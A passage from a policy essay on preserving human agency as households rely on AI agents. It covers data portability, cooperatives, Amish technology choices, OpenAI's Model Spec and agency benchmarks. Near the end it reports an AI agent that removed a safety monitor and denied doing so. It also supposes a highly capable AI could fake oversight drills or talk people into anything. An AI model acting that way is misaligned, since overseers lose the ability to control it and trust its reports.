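Drills could, however, help governments decide where to be strict. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (DG Humana, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 two groups that advise the European Commission called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. If a district can't get through a planned weekend without its AI, the drill has shown that its dependence is difficult to reverse.

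### Leaving with more than the invoices

Portable data and a right to leave protect the family against a provider that overcharges or mistreats them. European law already provides some of this protection, but stronger rules could require the provider to hand over what the agent has learned as well as the invoices, and require shops to accept the new agent. If such rules cut the time needed to switch providers from 60 hours to 10, the most the provider could charge after four years would fall from $80 a month to about $38.

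Telephone companies provide some evidence that this works. From 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they switched companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then cut its margins on those services, so the difficulty of leaving had been keeping prices up. British banks have gone further since 2013, moving a customer's current account within seven working days and redirecting payments sent to the old one. Only about a million accounts a year move this way, a small share of the total, but the right may still help customers who stay, because a bank that charges everybody the same has to worry about those who might leave.

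A complete record of how a household lives, in a form any company can read, would also be useful to a burglar or blackmailer. Portability helps only people who want a different agent and can find one. It doesn't help a couple who would like to live without any agent, or customers whose providers all rent the same model.

### Owning the agent together

Customers who own their provider can dismiss its managers, so they can contest how it treats them even when leaving is hard. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, because private companies saw little profit in running long lines to a few customers. Farmers formed cooperatives and built the lines with federal loans. About 900 electric cooperatives still serve around 42 million people.

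But members have to use their power. In 2016 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American advocacy group, found that fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections at most of these cooperatives. Perhaps those who didn't vote were content and would vote if prices doubled, but a board that doesn't expect members to vote still has a lot of freedom to act as it likes.

Money is the other difficulty. A cooperative of 100,000 households, each paying $25 a month, would collect $30 million a year. That could pay for computers to run an open-weight model but not for training a leading one. Governments can afford more. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025 with its training data and methods so that others could build a successor, but the model was well behind the best commercial ones. A family might also hesitate to let the state run its home. A family in a dispute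 with the tax office would not want the same government paying its bills and reading its post.

### How the Amish decide

People can also keep some tasks for themselves. The parents might let the agent handle the bills and repairs but go on cooking and writing to the grandmother themselves. This protects activities they care about, which a right to leave cannot do, but it is hard for one family to keep this up alone.

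The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, decide together which technologies to use. Each church district of roughly thirty families has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which members affirm twice a year before communion. The rules change over time. Leaders sometimes let a member try a device for a while to see how it affects family and church life before the district decides.

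Amish rules distinguish between using a technology and having it always at hand, though the results look inconsistent to outsiders. Amish churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes around 1910, partly because people who could ring each other might stop visiting. Later, many allowed a shared telephone in a hut at the end of a lane, where a farmer could call the vet but nobody would chat all evening. Most Amish people will ride in a car but not own one, because car ownership might scatter the community. Many refuse electricity from the public grid but run tools on compressed air or batteries. A household could apply the same distinction to AI by consulting an agent at a library once a week instead of installing one at home.

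The Amish have adopted technology selectively for more than a century while their numbers grew fast, so the practice can last. Their example is a less useful model for everyone else. Members share a religion and accept its authority, and a baptised adult who leaves may be shunned by family and friends. Children usually finish school at about fourteen, which also makes leaving harder. Women can vote on church matters but can't be ministers. A district can therefore protect its members from outside companies and still hold considerable power over them.

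The Amish also depend on the society they keep at a distance. They use its hospitals, hire its drivers and sell it furniture. If a hospital took bookings only from AI agents, thirty families could not overturn that policy by voting among themselves, although they would have a better chance than one family of persuading the hospital to keep a telephone line.

### Design before compensation

The Amish choose among machines that other people have designed. Santoni de Sio (2024), in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, argues that freedom is already at stake when people decide what to build. He thinks AI may weaken people's control over their own decisions and their responsibility for them, and may help governments and technology companies steer political debate. But he holds that these effects depend on design, and that AI could instead strengthen human control, workers' freedom and democratic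 participation.

This is why he doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, would be enough. *The future of work*, an article he wrote with colleagues, describes basic income as a way to compensate the losers from AI and proposes that an "inclusive and deliberate societal judgment" should also govern the technology's development. Compensation comes after somebody else has decided which jobs to automate and how. The article also calls for an idea of justice that covers more than distributing all-purpose goods such as income.

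Defenders of basic income, such as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, argue that money gives people the power to say no. It does let them refuse a bad job, because they have something else to live on, but it gives them less power to refuse an AI provider with no rivals. If a family couldn't do without an agent that cost $300 a month, a generous basic income would help them pay the bill but wouldn't free them from it. People who have lost their wages would still need the income.

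In 2018 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control". A system must respond to people's relevant reasons for acting, and at least one person who designs or uses it must understand it and recognise their own responsibility for what it does. The household's agent failed the first condition when it kept the house at 23 degrees after the grandmother had gone home. It could meet the second without giving the family any power, because the responsible person might be an engineer at the provider. Even if the agent met both conditions, the family would still need a way to hold that person accountable.

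### What developers promise

Some developers now say they want their models to support people's freedom. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The description's five values are human agency, faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

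OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to know people's real selves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its passage saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but must not treat that prediction as his decision. Mowshowitz broadly approves but notes that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

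A promise about the model also doesn't limit the company's own power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasonably argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. But OpenAI writes the Spec and can rewrite it, and the value of human agency doesn't stop the company from raising a price or closing an account.

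OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Researchers have begun to measure how far models support agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours, with 500 questions from simulated users for each. Another AI model scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for leaving a user's unusual values alone. In the learning test, where the average was 33.5%, users asked for guidance without the answer, but the typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer.

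Newer models did not reliably do better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% at keeping social boundaries, such as by refusing to be a user's partner or financial adviser, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values, so a single score for "agency" would hide such differences.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of ten more recent models, using 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns each.

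| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |

Models did worst on learning, and they encouraged dependence more often when the simulated user was a teenager. But the simulated users had instructions to keep pushing, and experts who read a sample of the conversations thought most of them put the model under significant or extreme pressure. The figures therefore describe how models behave when people try to make them misbehave, and models might do better in ordinary conversations. The OpenAI models tested were also older than the October Spec, so the results can't show whether its new wording changed anything.

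Such tests have a deeper problem when used to judge a household agent. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count it as harmful if a model does a student's task without teaching her anything, which makes sense for an essay. But a household agent is meant to relieve people of tasks like handling the electricity bill, and a user who got a lesson instead would look for another agent. For households, it matters more whether a family that has used an agent for years can still overrule it or stop using it, and no benchmark yet tests this.

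### Who carries the burden?

People could object that compulsory practice is paternalistic. The parents bought the agent to get rid of their paperwork, and a law that made them do some of it anyway would restore the burden for their own good. The case for making pilots practise is different, because passengers die if a pilot can't fly, while a father who forgets how to compare tariffs mostly harms himself.

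People who keep their practical skills also benefit others. Families who could manage without the agent keep its price down for those who couldn't, and everyone in a district is safer if somebody there can still mend a boiler. But only some people need to stay capable to provide these benefits. A government could pay volunteers and tradespeople to stay in practice, require power station operators to do so, and teach children the basics at school, where some paternalism is normal. For everyone else, the agent could have a practice setting that they can switch off, so it would interfere with them only under a rule they accept.

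Margondai and colleagues would worry that people will switch it off. They predict a final stage, "preference inversion", in which people feel that they want to be dependent. If that happens, asking people what they prefer won't reveal the problem. But an observer can't distinguish a person in that state from one who has thought about it and dislikes paperwork, and officials who claimed they could would be doing what Berlin feared. Offering people an annual trial without the agent seems better than overruling them.

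The burden would also fall unequally. Suppose a law made everyone do a fifth of their paperwork by hand. A family with six hours of paperwork a month would lose a little over an hour a month. A mother who spends two hours a day on her disabled son's claims and prescriptions would lose about twelve. Someone too ill to do the work might fail the requirement, and a cleaner with two jobs would have to do it late at night.

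Disabled people already know that control can turn into work. Britain's direct payments let them hire their own helpers, but Farquharson (2026) warns in his title that *Direct Payments should support a life, not create another system to manage*. The *Global SDS Standards*, a list of principles for support that disabled people direct themselves, call for a budget the person controls, little administration, and free help with hiring and managing staff. Applied to AI, these principles mean that a blind man should have the final say over his agent without having to practise reading bills he can't see. His fallback could be a second agent, or a person at an advice centre whose job is to stay in practice. The public would pay for that person, which is fairer than charging the people who most need relief.

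### If others don't hold back

A company that keeps spare engineers and rehearses failures has higher costs than one that doesn't, so competition may drive it out of business before a failure happens. Requiring every company in a country to prepare removes this disadvantage within that country. How much the rule demands also matters. Paying 20 people out of 2,000 to stay ready adds about 1% to a wage bill, whereas making all 2,000 do a fifth of their work by hand could ruin the firm.

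Countries have no common regulator, so one that gave up its reserves might sell food and machines more cheaply than the others for years. Amish furniture makers survive competition from factories largely because some customers will pay more for handmade tables, but nobody pays extra for electricity from a grid whose operators practise for failures. Still, a country buys these safeguards for its own protection, as it does grain stores or an army, and can fund them from taxes without adding to its exporters' costs. Voters may not keep paying, though, if twenty years pass without a failure.

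These measures might all fail to restrain an AI far more capable than the people using it. Such a system could talk a cooperative's members into anything, or make a failed annual drill look like a success. Under OpenAI's Spec, its model should support correction and shutdown, as Mowshowitz reports, but Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

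The safeguards act first on people and companies, while they are still deciding how much to hand over. A country with several providers, working farms and trained engineers has less reason to put one system in charge of everything, and can take a task back from a system that begins to worry it. This works only as long as the AI can't prevent it. If Sparrow is right that a superintelligence could defeat any limit people set, homegrown food and portable data would not help, and the important decision is whether to build it. The Commission's advisers come closest to addressing that decision when they ask, in DG Humana's summary, for the pace of development to match the danger.
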